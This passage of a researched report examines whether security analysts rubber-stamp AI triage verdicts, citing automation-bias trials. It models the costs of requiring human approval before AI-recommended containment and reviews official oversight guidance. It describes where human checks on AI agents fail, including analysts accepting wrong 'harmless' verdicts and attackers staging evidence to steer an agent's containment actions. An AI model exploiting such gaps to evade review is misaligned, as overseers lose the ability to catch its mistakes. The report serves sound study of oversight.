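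The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, 11 of which expert graders had judged malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to introduce mistakes. To create a missed attack, Bono changed the verdict on a malicious email to harmless and attached an explanation written for a similar harmless one. For example, an email impersonating Microsoft 365 got the explanation for a real Microsoft 365 message.

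Each queue contained one missed attack and one false alarm of this kind, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails that the agent had labelled correctly. Bono told the aware group that the agent was right about 80% of the time when it labelled an email malicious and about 95% of the time when it labelled one harmless. These rates matched the agent's accuracy in each queue.

The table shows how often the aware group agreed with each type of verdict and how often the control group gave the same answer without seeing the verdict.

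| Agent's verdict | Aware group | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% | 6 points |
| Malicious, wrong (a false alarm) | 54% | 48% | 6 points |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% | 21 points |
| Harmless, wrong (a missed attack) | 46% | 17% | 29 points |

The two 6-point differences could easily be due to chance, but the other two are statistically significant. About 26 of the 56 aware analysts let the seeded attack through, compared with 9 of the 52 controls.

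### What "not rubber-stamping" covers

In Bono's study, when the agent called an email harmless, seeing the verdict made analysts much more likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. When the agent called an email malicious, analysts who saw the verdict agreed with it about as often as the controls did without seeing it. Bono's conclusion that analysts do not simply "rubber stamp" the agent's verdicts is therefore fair only for malicious verdicts, shown in the top half of the table. The paper's abstract limits the claim to those verdicts, but its discussion does not.

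Even for malicious verdicts, the aware group passed 54% of the false alarms. The controls passed 48% of them without advice, so the emails themselves seem to have misled people more than the agent did. Bono made sure that the false explanations did not obviously conflict with the emails, and this probably favoured harmless emails that already looked a bit like phishing.

The scoring also encouraged suspicion. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so calling an email malicious was the better choice even if the chance that it was malicious was only one in four. The control group wrongly flagged 35% of the ordinary harmless emails.

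Analysts can therefore avoid rubber-stamping and still be poor at catching false alarms. If an analyst checks the finance manager's sign-ins independently but makes the same mistake as the model, the manager still loses access to her account.

The trial was also too small to rule out an effect on false alarms, because each analyst saw only one. On a rough calculation from the published percentages, the aware group's true rate of passing false alarms could be from about 13 points below the controls' to 25 points above it. For missed attacks, the same calculation gives 12 to 46 points above. The gap between the two effects is 23 points, give or take about 25, so the trial suggests that verdicts of "harmless" sway analysts more but does not prove it. The correctly labelled emails show the same pattern, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

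The order of the emails is another possible cause. In the aware group, the seeded missed attack was the only malicious email among the last 20, whereas in the control group it could appear anywhere. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites a 2018 finding by Sawyer and Hancock that people get worse at detecting malicious emails as these get rarer. Some of the 29 points may come from the long run of harmless emails rather than from the verdict. A comparison with the blind group could have settled this, because that group had the same order without the verdicts, but Bono's comparison of errors leaves it out.

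The aware group spent about 2.8 minutes on each malicious email, compared with 1.9 for the control group. (The paper labels these figures as seconds, but they match the reported session lengths only as minutes.) Bono thinks the extra time suggests that analysts investigated the agent's malicious verdicts themselves. That is plausible, but these emails also came first, when the task was new. The aware group was faster on harmless emails, at 1.8 minutes compared with 2.4, though this difference could be due to chance.

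### Whether to hide the harmless verdicts

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues for keeping it that way because analysts mostly agree with harmless verdicts anyway and spend a lot of time reviewing them. If analysts reviewed only the emails the agent called malicious, they would find 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the controls, assuming the agent makes no mistakes. With a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, the figure falls to 3.1 times. In both cases, about 83% of the gain comes from skipping the harmless emails.

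But the aware analysts caught 54% of the attacks that the agent had labelled harmless, and they would catch none of them if the software closed those emails first. If 50 of every 1,000 harmless verdicts are wrong, as Bono told the aware group, analysts who reviewed all 1,000 would catch about 27 attacks and wrongly flag about 133 harmless emails. The review would take about 30 hours, or a little over an hour per attack caught. Whether it is worth that time depends on what a missed attack could lead to.

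Bono also concludes that the productivity gain does not reduce protection. If the agent missed a fifth of attacks, analysts who skipped emails the agent judged harmless would find 70% of all malicious emails, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for experience, the estimated difference is 4 percentage points and is not statistically significant. However, a trial of this size could easily miss a real difference, and the estimate is larger than the 3 points Bono gave as an example of an acceptable margin.

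The case for automatic closure is therefore strongest when the agent misses almost nothing. It also assumes that the only options are to show an email with the agent's verdict or not to show it. The control group saw the emails without a verdict and caught 83% of the same attacks, but also raised many more false alarms.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested a medical model that withheld some of its predictions from clinicians. Withholding them reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, which in that experiment were patients whom the clinicians wrongly left untreated. The clinicians still had to decide every case, whereas analysts don't decide on an email that their software has already closed, so the result suggests only that less advice doesn't always mean fewer missed cases.

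Some limits apply to the whole trial. Microsoft employs Bono and sells the agent. The seeded errors used emails that the agent had classified correctly. Its real mistakes probably involve harder emails, which people may also find harder to classify. Analysts worked through one short queue after hearing how accurate the agent was, so the trial could not show whether they would check less after months of correct verdicts. They also only classified emails, and an analyst may want stronger evidence to lock a colleague out of an account than to label a message malicious.

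### People working with other language models

In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave 58 non-experts a language model they could question freely. In one task, 34 people judged six emails, three alone and three with Llama2-7B. In the other, 24 people with a computing background judged four samples of network traffic, first two alone and then two with GPT-4. Both models are several generations old.

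| What happened | Emails | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| The person corrected a mistake after the model gave the right answer | 14 | 14 |
| The person gave up a right answer for the model's wrong one | 3 | 5 |
| The person kept a wrong answer although the model was right | 8 | 6 |

Participants ignored good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. This is only limited reassurance that people catch bad advice, because the models rarely gave any. Only 9% of Llama's answers and 13% of GPT-4's were wrong, and many others were inconclusive. In the email task, participants were more likely to follow the model when its answer sounded definite, whether or not it was right.

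The models helped overall. With GPT-4, participants recognised 75% of the intrusions, up from 59% when they worked alone. But everyone in that task worked alone first, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, ran two focus groups of master's students with a background in cybersecurity. Eleven worked unaided, and ten could use any language model. The tasks included phishing, suspicious foreign sign-ins and choosing a response to an incident. The assisted group did better on most easy and medium tasks. Its members also agreed more about containment, and more of them rated isolating affected machines and disabling compromised accounts as highly appropriate.

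On one hard question about defence strategies, several assisted students chose the wrong answer. Pekaric and colleagues see a risk of automation bias in such results, but they planted no wrong advice and did not compare the models' answers with the students'. A student may therefore have copied a mistake from the model or made it independently. The paper also reports that only 18% of the unaided group recognised a particular legitimate email, which seems hard to reconcile with the 64% it gives as that group's lowest score on the phishing questions.

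People can also distrust advice because it comes from a machine. In *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment*, van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues (2026) gave 57 master's students eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre and varied whether the final recommendation was attributed to a human expert or an AI algorithm. Students tended to disagree more with recommendations labelled as AI-generated. Those with more security expertise tended to agree with the recommendations, while expertise in machine learning made no difference.

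The two experiments set different tasks, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the Microsoft trial. The students gave an opinion on a report, whereas Microsoft's analysts worked under time pressure for a bonus and knew that the AI's "harmless" verdicts were 95% accurate. Someone who is sceptical about AI in general may still accept its verdict on the twentieth email of the day. Distrust can also do harm, because an analyst who refuses a correct recommendation to disable the finance manager's account leaves the attacker with access to it.

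### Alarms and levels of automation

Two experiments tested simpler automation without a language model. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, volunteers at an American university played junior analysts who had to escalate or dismiss alerts about impossible travel, the same kind of alert as the finance manager's. Each alert gave the two cities, the time between sign-ins and the likelihood that the user was on a VPN. Half the alerts were false alarms for 25 participants, and 86% were false alarms for the other 26.

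The group with more false alarms spent 21 seconds per alert, compared with 16 in the other group. They escalated an average of 69% of the real attacks, compared with 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The median share of their escalations that were correct was 33%, compared with 80% in the other group.

Most of this fall follows from the higher share of false alarms, although the paper treats it as worse performance by the analysts. If the group with fewer false alarms had faced 86% false alarms, with the same detection rate and the same error rate on harmless alerts, only about 40% of its escalations would have been correct. Both groups also classified about three-quarters of all alerts correctly. An increase in harmless escalations therefore doesn't show that a SOC's analysts have stopped paying attention, because attacks may have become rarer.

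In *The Effect of Varying Levels of Automation during Initial Triage*, participants sorted time-sensitive alerts with help that ranged from none to full automation. In preliminary results, they tended to prefer intermediate levels and did somewhat better with them, though the abstract gives no figures.

Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts and found that they wanted tasks to be done entirely by humans or fully automated, and had little interest in arrangements in between. An approval gate is one such arrangement. The survey did not measure errors, but analysts who dislike approving a machine's proposals may put little effort into checking them.

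In an earlier paper, *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) proposed four conditions for limiting automation bias in SOCs, including training and regular checks on how well the automation performs. They did not test these conditions in an experiment.

### Evidence from older automation

Research on automation bias began with aircraft and other control systems. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in more detail.

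Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. Half had help from a computer. They knew that it could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always right. The computer failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

Students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not announce, while those without it missed 0.18. Students with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still responded correctly to more events overall than students without it, about 89% compared with 84%, because the computer was usually right. In a later experiment with 144 students, adding a second crew member did not reduce how often students missed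 events or followed wrong instructions.

Unlike in the Microsoft trial, students in the flight task followed wrong instructions to act more often than they overlooked unannounced problems, so advice not to act is not always more persuasive than advice to act. However, acting took only the push of a button, and there was no unaided comparison for the wrong instructions. Which error is more common probably depends on how easy each response is and what people would do without advice.

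Skitka also tested whether people follow wrong instructions because they never look at the other evidence or because they look and then discount it. In a written scenario, 70 students had to choose between a flight computer and engine gauges that disagreed, and Skitka told them how reliable each was. They showed no general preference for the computer and mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the flight task had probably not looked at the other evidence. If the same is true in a SOC, the analyst who wrongly clears the finance manager's account is more likely to have left the VPN log unopened than to have read it and still followed the model's advice.

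*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation generally improved routine performance but made people worse at coping when it failed. This harm was most likely when the automation selected actions as well as analysing information. A model that recommends disabling an account is selecting an action, even if it has no permission to carry it out.

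Many experiments on automation bias used people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew little about. Where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. This is a good reason to discount results from students. It also makes the Microsoft result more notable, because professional analysts doing a familiar task still missed many more attacks when they saw a verdict of "harmless".

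### Bias, sensible reliance, fatigue and lack of skill

Suppose an analyst closes the alert on a real theft after the model calls it harmless. The analyst may have shown automation bias, reasonably trusted a model that is usually right, been too tired to check anything, or not known how to read a VPN log. Alberdi et al. (2009) warn that calling all such errors "over-reliance" can hide their causes and lead to the wrong remedy. For example, training would help an analyst who can't read the log but not one who is too tired to check it.

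An unaided comparison group can help show whether analysts' errors come from a lack of skill. In the Microsoft trial, 83% of the controls recognised the seeded attacks, so most analysts evidently had the skill to catch them. On the false alarms, the controls did almost as badly as the aware group, so a lack of skill may explain those errors.

Fatigue is harder to separate out. Comparing groups with equal workloads removes most of its effect, provided that the difficult cases come at the same point in the session, which they did not in the Microsoft trial. In the impossible-travel experiment, participants decided faster as the session went on, which the paper attributes to either practice or fatigue.

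Sensible reliance is the hardest to tell from bias, because it also produces errors. Under Microsoft's scoring, an analyst who copied every verdict without opening an email would have earned 35 of 40 points. Based on the published percentages, the average aware analyst earned about 33 and the average control about 29. Copying was also the fastest method, and pay depended on both speed and accuracy. An aware analyst who let the seeded attack through may therefore have been responding rationally to the incentives. Bono doesn't report whether the analyst opened the files that showed the attack, which one would need to know to call the error bias.

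The flight experiment comes closest to isolating bias. The gauges were always right and took only a glance to read, so there was little reason to trust the computer over them. But the students were also busy with a joystick tracking task, and some may have decided that it deserved more attention than the gauges.

| Study | Source of the advice | Planted mistakes | Unaided comparison | Other explanations it can test |
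|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bono | Language-model agent, with altered verdicts | Yes | Separate group | Lack of skill |
| Tariq and colleagues | Llama2-7B and GPT-4 | No, but the right answers were known | Same people | Lack of skill, in part |
| Pekaric and colleagues | Any language model | No | Separate group | None reliably |
| van Gerwen and colleagues | Reports labelled as human or AI | None reported | No | Effect of the label only |
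| Skitka | Flight computer | Yes | Separate group, for missed events | Lack of skill and most fatigue |

These explanations are even harder to separate using records from daily work. Banstola and colleagues report that when the university SOC's assistant was offline for maintenance, three analysts asked when it would be back, but that could reflect either bias or sensible reliance. Thurner and colleagues propose a more useful experiment that would compare junior and senior analysts under time pressure, with and without a language model, and vary the reasoning, sources and confidence that the model shows. If the experiment also recorded which logs each analyst opened, it could show whether they had looked at the evidence before they agreed.

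### Where a missing check does most harm

If the model labels an alert harmless, there is no containment action for a human to approve, and the case may close with less scrutiny than any other. The Microsoft trial suggests that such verdicts also sway analysts most.

The table roughly estimates the consequences for the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, with 120 real attacks and a model that is right 90% of the time. It assumes, for illustration, that analysts would handle containment as Microsoft's participants handled emails.

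| Arrangement | Attacks contained, out of 120 | Harmless events contained, out of 880 |
|---|---|---|
| Software follows the model without review | 108 | 88 |
| Analysts approve each containment, and harmless verdicts close by themselves | 95 | 48 |
| Analysts review every alert and see the verdict | 102 | 158 |
| Analysts review every alert without advice | 99 | 319 |

At the approval gate, analysts prevent 40 false containments but also reject 13 correct ones. The gate doesn't catch the 12 attacks that the model classified as harmless. If analysts also review the harmless verdicts, they catch about six of those attacks but cut off another 111 legitimate users or machines. Real analysts would probably contain fewer harmless events, since they don't earn four points for suspicion. They might also catch fewer attacks, because a model's real mistakes are likely to be harder to spot than seeded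 ones.

Advice not to contain may therefore need more checking than advice to contain, though most approval systems check it less. Complaints from locked-out users can also expose a false containment, but a missed attack prompts no such complaints. Competition among vendors can make the problem worse. *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, a review of 48 articles, says that automated tools compete on low false-positive rates, but also that SOCs cannot tolerate false negatives. A vendor can lower its false-positive rate by making its model quicker to call an alert harmless, which produces more of the verdicts that nobody has to approve.

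A SOC could hardly examine all 804 harmless verdicts in the example as closely as the 196 recommendations to contain. It would have to choose which verdicts to reopen and how many mistaken lockouts to accept to find one more attack. Accepting 111 lockouts to find six more attacks would be worthwhile if each attack could spread ransomware through a hospital, but not if each involved one mailbox with nothing valuable in it.

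## When waiting for a person costs more than a mistaken containment

Requiring approval can also do harm when the model recommends containment, because a real intruder keeps working while the request waits, and the reviewer may refuse a correct recommendation. A team can weigh these losses against the false containments that reviewers prevent, if it is willing to estimate both roughly.

### The cost of asking first

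Suppose software can either carry out a recommended containment at once or wait for an analyst to approve it. Comparing the two options requires eight quantities.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the recommendation is right | 0.9 |
| C | Cost of a false containment | Depends on the target |
| h | Share of wrong recommendations that reviewers reject | 0.46 |
| m | Share of right recommendations that reviewers reject | 0.12 |
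| d | Loss per minute while a real attack continues | $200 |
| t | Time until the reviewer decides | 10 minutes |
| L | Loss if a real attack is left alone | $500,000 |
| r | Cost of the review itself | $0 |

The values of h and m come from Bono's phishing trial, and the others are illustrative.

If the software acts at once, false containments cost an average of (1 − p)C per recommendation. Reviewers prevent a share h of them, so approval saves (1 − p)hC. What it costs depends mainly on the recommendations that were right. Each of those attacks runs for another t minutes, which costs dt, and reviewers wrongly reject a share m of the recommendations, which adds an average of mL. With the cost of the review included, approval is worthwhile when

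(1 − p)hC > p(dt + mL) + r

In the example, each real attack costs an average of $2,000 from the delay and $60,000 from wrong rejections. Nine recommendations in ten are right, so approval costs 0.9 × $62,000, or $55,800, per recommendation. If wrongly isolating a laptop costs $20,000, approval saves only 0.1 × 0.46 × $20,000, or $920. If wrongly isolating a hospital server costs $2 million, approval saves $92,000 and is worthwhile. Approval breaks even when a false containment costs about $1.2 million.

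Only $1,800 of the $55,800 comes from delay. The other $54,000 comes from reviewers refusing to contain real attacks, so instant answers from the same reviewers would barely reduce the total.

### How the answer changes

The next table changes one value at a time and shows how costly a false containment must be before approval pays for itself.

| Change to the example | Break-even cost of a false containment |
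|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million |
| The model is right 70% of the time | $314,000 |
| The model is right 99% of the time | $13.3 million |
| Reviewers reject only 2% of right recommendations | $235,000 |
| Reviewers reject 90% of wrong recommendations | $620,000 |
| The request waits eight hours | $3.1 million |
| An uncontained attack costs $50,000 | $157,000 |

A more accurate model weakens the case for approval, because reviewers have fewer false containments to catch and more correct ones to reject by mistake. The 70% row roughly matches the models Barnes tested in OpenSec.

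For the finance manager, a single impossible-travel alert might justify a p of only 0.5. If mistakenly cutting off her account before the filing deadline would cost $150,000, approval saves $34,500 and costs $31,000, so it is barely worthwhile. On a quiet day, when the same mistake might cost $5,000, approval saves only $1,150.

Someone has to supply these costs. Analysts rarely see them because, according to *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, the thresholds that reflect them are usually hidden inside models. Rough ratings may be enough, since a team that knows only that a server is worth far more than a laptop can often still tell which side of the break-even point each is on. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (2026), the outside party that designed the test network's functions rated each class of computer from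 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Setting r to zero is reasonable if r counts only pay, since ten minutes of an analyst's time costs little next to the other figures. But approvals also take attention, which *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* treats as the main limit on what a detection team can find. An analyst who spends the night approving laptop isolations has less attention left for the server.

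The formula compares approval with software that nobody checks. Suppose instead that the software contains first and an analyst reviews the action within the same ten minutes. If this analyst makes the same mistakes as the approver, he will wrongly lift 12% of the correct containments, so the loss mL occurs under both arrangements and drops out of the comparison. Approval beforehand is then better when

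(1 − p)hC₀ > pdt

where C₀ is the harm a false containment does before the reviewer lifts it. In the example, C₀ has to exceed about $39,000. If the hospital server's $2 million builds up evenly over eight hours, ten minutes offline costs about $42,000, so asking first is slightly better. Ten minutes without a laptop costs about $400 on the same basis, and the software should act first. Delay matters much more in this comparison, but only if someone really does the review.

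The formula assumes that a rejection is final, but the same attack may raise another alert an hour later. If analysts eventually catch half of the attacks they first dismissed, at little extra cost, the break-even point falls to about $626,000. The formula also treats each recommendation as a separate event, although one fault can produce hundreds of wrong recommendations at once.

An attacker can also lower the chance that a recommendation is right, as Enriquez did with simulated attacks that made Microsoft's software disable accounts. An attacker who knows what triggers an isolation can stage that evidence on the server whose loss would harm the hospital most. The expected cost of isolating that server is then close to the full $2 million, rather than a tenth of it. If staged evidence pushed p down to 0.5 overall, the break-even point would fall to $135,000. Approval helps here only if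 reviewers can recognise staged evidence. The attacker could also flood reviewers with requests, so each one waits longer and gets less scrutiny.

### How fast intruders move and analysts respond

The least realistic part of the example is the steady loss of $200 a minute, because an intruder may do little for an hour and then copy a database in five minutes. Estimating the chance that the intruder causes the full $500,000 loss while the request is pending makes more sense. If that chance is 10%, approval costs $93,600, slightly more than the $92,000 it saves on the hospital server.

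Published figures on intruders' speed measure different things. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports breakout time, the time from an intruder's first access to the move to another system. Among criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. ReliaQuest (2026), which sells automated security operations, gives an average of 34 minutes. Stealing data usually takes longer. According to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), intruders stole data within 72 minutes in the fastest quarter of intrusions, down from 285 minutes a year earlier.

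Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) describes a slower pace across 661 cases, most of them at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. Intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to target Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions, and data theft came about 79 hours after the attack began. Each company reports on its own cases, which probably explains part of the difference. A SOC should not treat 29 minutes as the deadline for every alert.

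Attackers have often stolen data by the time an alert arrives. In the Sophos cases, the theft typically came nearly two hours before anyone detected the attack, so faster approval would not have saved that data, though it could have prevented later harm. Sophos confirmed data theft in half of its ransomware cases, and in some other cases attackers stole data before defenders stopped the encryption.

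Breakout time is a poor guide to how quickly a stolen account must be contained, because a thief who signs in to a cloud service may never need a second machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) describes criminals who phone employees, pose as IT staff and talk them into granting access. In one case, a group went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. If whoever stole the finance manager's account worked that fast, a ten-minute wait would be too long. One incident doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason to estimate the danger of delay separately for accounts and laptops.

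*M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's incident-response business Mandiant, gives a median time of 22 seconds between a first break-in and the hand-off to a second criminal group, down from more than eight hours in 2022. The hand-off is so fast because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. The figure does not measure how soon the second group does damage. Kutscher recommends treating routine malware alerts as urgent, because serious intruders may already have a way in. But the report also gives the median dwell time, the period an intruder goes undetected, as 14 days overall and 122 days for espionage. Waiting ten more minutes for approval will rarely matter when an intruder has already been there for four months.

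Figures on analysts' response times are less reliable. ReliaQuest says organisations can contain threats in four minutes with automation, compared with 16 hours by hand, but its announcement gives the 16 hours both as a maximum and as an average. For 2024, ReliaQuest put containment without automation at 6.3 hours. Analysts are unlikely to have become two and a half times slower in a year, so the cases or the method probably changed. Containment by hand also usually includes the investigation. If software has already investigated and an analyst is on duty, approval adds only the time to read the case and answer.

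A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* compared human review with automatic containment more directly. Human review contained 32 of 73 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes. Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes but contained only 17 attacks, and 2 of its 16 daily actions were wrongful. In this simulation, recognising more attacks mattered more than acting faster. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the 20-minute gap does not show how much time automation would save on a particular attack.

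Waiting for approval becomes expensive when nobody is at work to give it. Sophos reports that criminals launched 88% of ransomware outside business hours. If business hours are 8am to 6pm on weekdays, about 70% of all hours fall outside them, so criminals do favor nights and weekends, but less strongly than the 88% suggests. In the hospital example, isolating the server needs approval during the day. At night, if the request would wait eight hours, requiring approval costs $140,400 and saves $92,000, so the software should isolate the server at once. That conclusion fails if the hospital also has nobody on duty to lift a mistaken isolation, because a longer outage raises C.

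### Two containments that hit the wrong target

The harm from a false containment includes the time people need to notice it, find the cause and undo it. Two incidents from 2025, neither of which resulted from a language model's advice, show how much that time can vary.

On 6 February, an employee at Cloudflare, which runs internet services for other companies, was handling a report about a phishing site hosted on R2, Cloudflare's storage service. The employee disabled the gateway through which all customers reach R2, instead of the part of R2 that held the site. According to Cloudflare (2025), every request to R2 failed for 59 minutes, and services that depended on it, such as video streaming, failed too.

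Staff found the cause 28 minutes after the outage began. Four minutes later, they tried to switch the gateway back on, but the tool for doing so relied on R2 and was also down. They had to call in a team with deeper access to the system, and service returned 31 minutes after the diagnosis. Cloudflare lost none of the data stored on R2, but some customer logs never arrived, with losses of up to 13.6% for deliveries to R2. Switching the gateway back on could not recover them.

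A person made this mistake using a tool that did not prevent it. Cloudflare has since changed the tool to block anyone from disabling services in the company's own accounts. It also planned to restrict unusual disablements to a smaller group of senior staff and to require a second person's approval for them. The block is more reliable than a second approval, because a second person looking at the same screen might also miss that the account belonged to Cloudflare. It also leads to almost no missed attacks, since shutting down all of R2 would hardly ever be the right response to one phishing site.

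The Microsoft Entra lockouts in April also began with a protective step. According to a support statement quoted by Office 365 for IT Pros, Microsoft invalidated sign-in tokens it had mistakenly logged, although it had no indication of unauthorised access to them. This accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might have leaked, and Entra blocked accounts now rated as at risk.

Administrators had little help working out what had happened. The writer found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health dashboard. Microsoft said in its statement that the alerts occurred on 20 April, but the writer's log recorded the change to his account at 05:01 UTC on 19 April. An administrator who relied on the statement could have concluded that a lockout on the 19th had another cause, perhaps a real theft.

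Reversal was much easier than at Cloudflare, at least for this writer, because he could clear the block himself through a self-service page. Such a page reduces the harm of a mistaken lockout if its identity check is strong enough to keep a thief from using it, but users cannot restore a hospital server this way.

If a single faulty alert locks out 500 employees and each loses $100 of work, the false containment costs $50,000. A team that counts this as 500 separate $100 mistakes will underestimate the value of checking the alert carefully once.

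### Milder first steps

A team can also impose partial restrictions while it waits for approval of a full lockout. In a webcast reported by SC Media, Dan Brostron of Palo Alto Networks recommended that software reduce a user's privileges, require stronger authentication or put a computer into a restricted "risk state" while analysts investigate. Palo Alto Networks sells products that do this, but the reasoning doesn't depend on them. A partial restriction does less harm than a lockout if it is mistaken, and it can slow a real attacker before approval arrives.

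*A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) reaches a similar result mathematically. During an attack, the model's defender can wait, defend or reset the system, and defending always costs less than resetting. The best choice depends on how these costs compare with the cost of a completed intrusion. In one version, where an attack causes no loss until it succeeds, the defender should reset if the cost of resetting is low, defend if only the cost of defending is low, and wait if both costs are high.

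The test for an immediate mild step is similar to the one for approval. Let c be its cost when the recommendation is wrong, and s the share of the delay loss it prevents when the recommendation is right. The step is worth adding when

psdt > (1 − p)c

A measure that prevents half of the delay loss in the example is worthwhile as long as a mistake costs less than $9,000. Asking the finance manager to sign in again with a stronger check would cost far less than that, since it would take her only a minute or two.

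A containment step that sounds mild may still be disruptive. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* assumes that restricting a computer's external connections reduces availability half as much as shutting it down. That ratio may suit an office laptop, whose owner can still work on local files, but a server that exists to answer outside requests is useless either way.

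Mild steps also differ in what they stop. Removing the finance manager's right to release payments prevents a fraudulent transfer, but a thief can still copy every file she can read. Stronger authentication works against someone who has only her password, but it is less effective against a caller who has already talked her through one sign-in and can do so again. Kutscher warns that this kind of interactive deception frequently gets past traditional multifactor authentication. A stolen session cookie bypasses the check altogether.

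In her case, the software could therefore end her sessions, suspend her payment rights and require a physical security key for the next sign-in, while the duty officer calls her on a known number. The officer would still have to check applications that keep their own sessions. If she has her key with her, she loses a few minutes and cannot release payments until the call. The result of the sign-in also gives the reviewer evidence that the original recommendation lacked, which should make both kinds of wrong decision less likely.

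The stronger check can stay in place even if the officer decides against disabling the account. It could then reduce the largest cost in the example, the loss from real attacks that reviewers wrongly dismiss. If the check halved that loss, the cost of approval would fall from $55,800 to $28,800.

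## What law and official guidance require

A cost comparison assumes that the company is free to choose between human approval and automatic containment. It usually is under the two EU laws most likely to apply, the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), because neither contains a general rule that a person must approve a containment action before it takes effect. Security agencies recommend more than these laws require, but their advice is binding only if a contract or a regulator makes it so.

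Rules also differ in whether they allow software to contain a threat before a person reviews the action. If a rule requires a person to decide, the software cannot disable the finance manager's account until someone chooses to. If it requires only that a person be able to intervene, the software can disable the account at once, provided that someone can stop or reverse the action.

### The six-agency guide

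The most direct official advice on approval is in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The directorate wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May. It covers AI agents in general, mainly those built on language models, and according to its disclaimer it should not be treated as legal advice.

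The agencies recommend that no agent carry out a high-impact action without a person's prior approval. They also want a person to review or approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as system resets, network egress (traffic leaving the network) and deleting critical records. They advise organisations to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

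None of these examples is a containment action. A system reset resembles isolating a host because both interrupt the machine's user. Blocking an address is closer to the opposite of network egress, because it closes a route out. A SOC therefore has to apply the criteria itself, much as it does when it sets approval levels based on an action's consequences.

Elsewhere in the guide, the agencies advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The guide makes more sense if an agent may still prepare a high-impact action for a person to approve. Taken literally, the restriction would exclude any agent that can lock people out of their accounts, even with approval, and the guide's advice on approving high-impact actions would apply to almost nothing.

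The agencies want system designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. That wording allows a vendor to set the threshold for a customer who has never seen it. It also allows a SOC to adopt a rule that requires approval only when the model's confidence is low, which in practice leaves the decision to the model. A rule based on the target, such as "always ask before isolating a server", avoids this.

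Some of the other recommendations do not suit containment well. The agencies say an uncertain agent should fail safe by stopping and passing the case to a person. Stopping is safe for an agent that processes invoices, but an agent that stops before containing a real theft leaves the thief with access. The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and adding a person's approval when the stakes are high, but agents that lack the same facts can all approve the same mistake.

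An advisory model takes no actions, so the advice on approval hardly affects it. The recommendation to check critical parts of an agent's output against multiple sources, and to log which tools it used and what it retrieved, is more useful here. In the finance manager's case, that log would show whether the model had opened the VPN records.

### NIST and industrial systems

The NIST guideline by Nelson and colleagues, Special Publication 800-61 Revision 3, is more permissive. It lets organisations mix automatic and manual containment, and has no general requirement that a person approve either. NIST's Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the institute's Cybersecurity Framework to AI, including the use of AI in defence. Both documents are voluntary for private companies, and a security operations centre can follow them whether or not it seeks approval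 before containing a threat.

Official advice is stricter for operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines. CISA and its partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* in December 2025. The agencies warn against relying on language models for safety decisions in these environments and want people to remain responsible for safety.

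In a power station, a containment decision made for security reasons can also be a safety decision. If software isolates the workstation operators use to monitor a turbine, the turbine may keep running while nobody can see its temperature. An analyst in a distant SOC may not know this, so the analyst's approval alone would be a weak safeguard, and someone who runs the plant should also have a say.

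### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. One of these duties is human oversight, under Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

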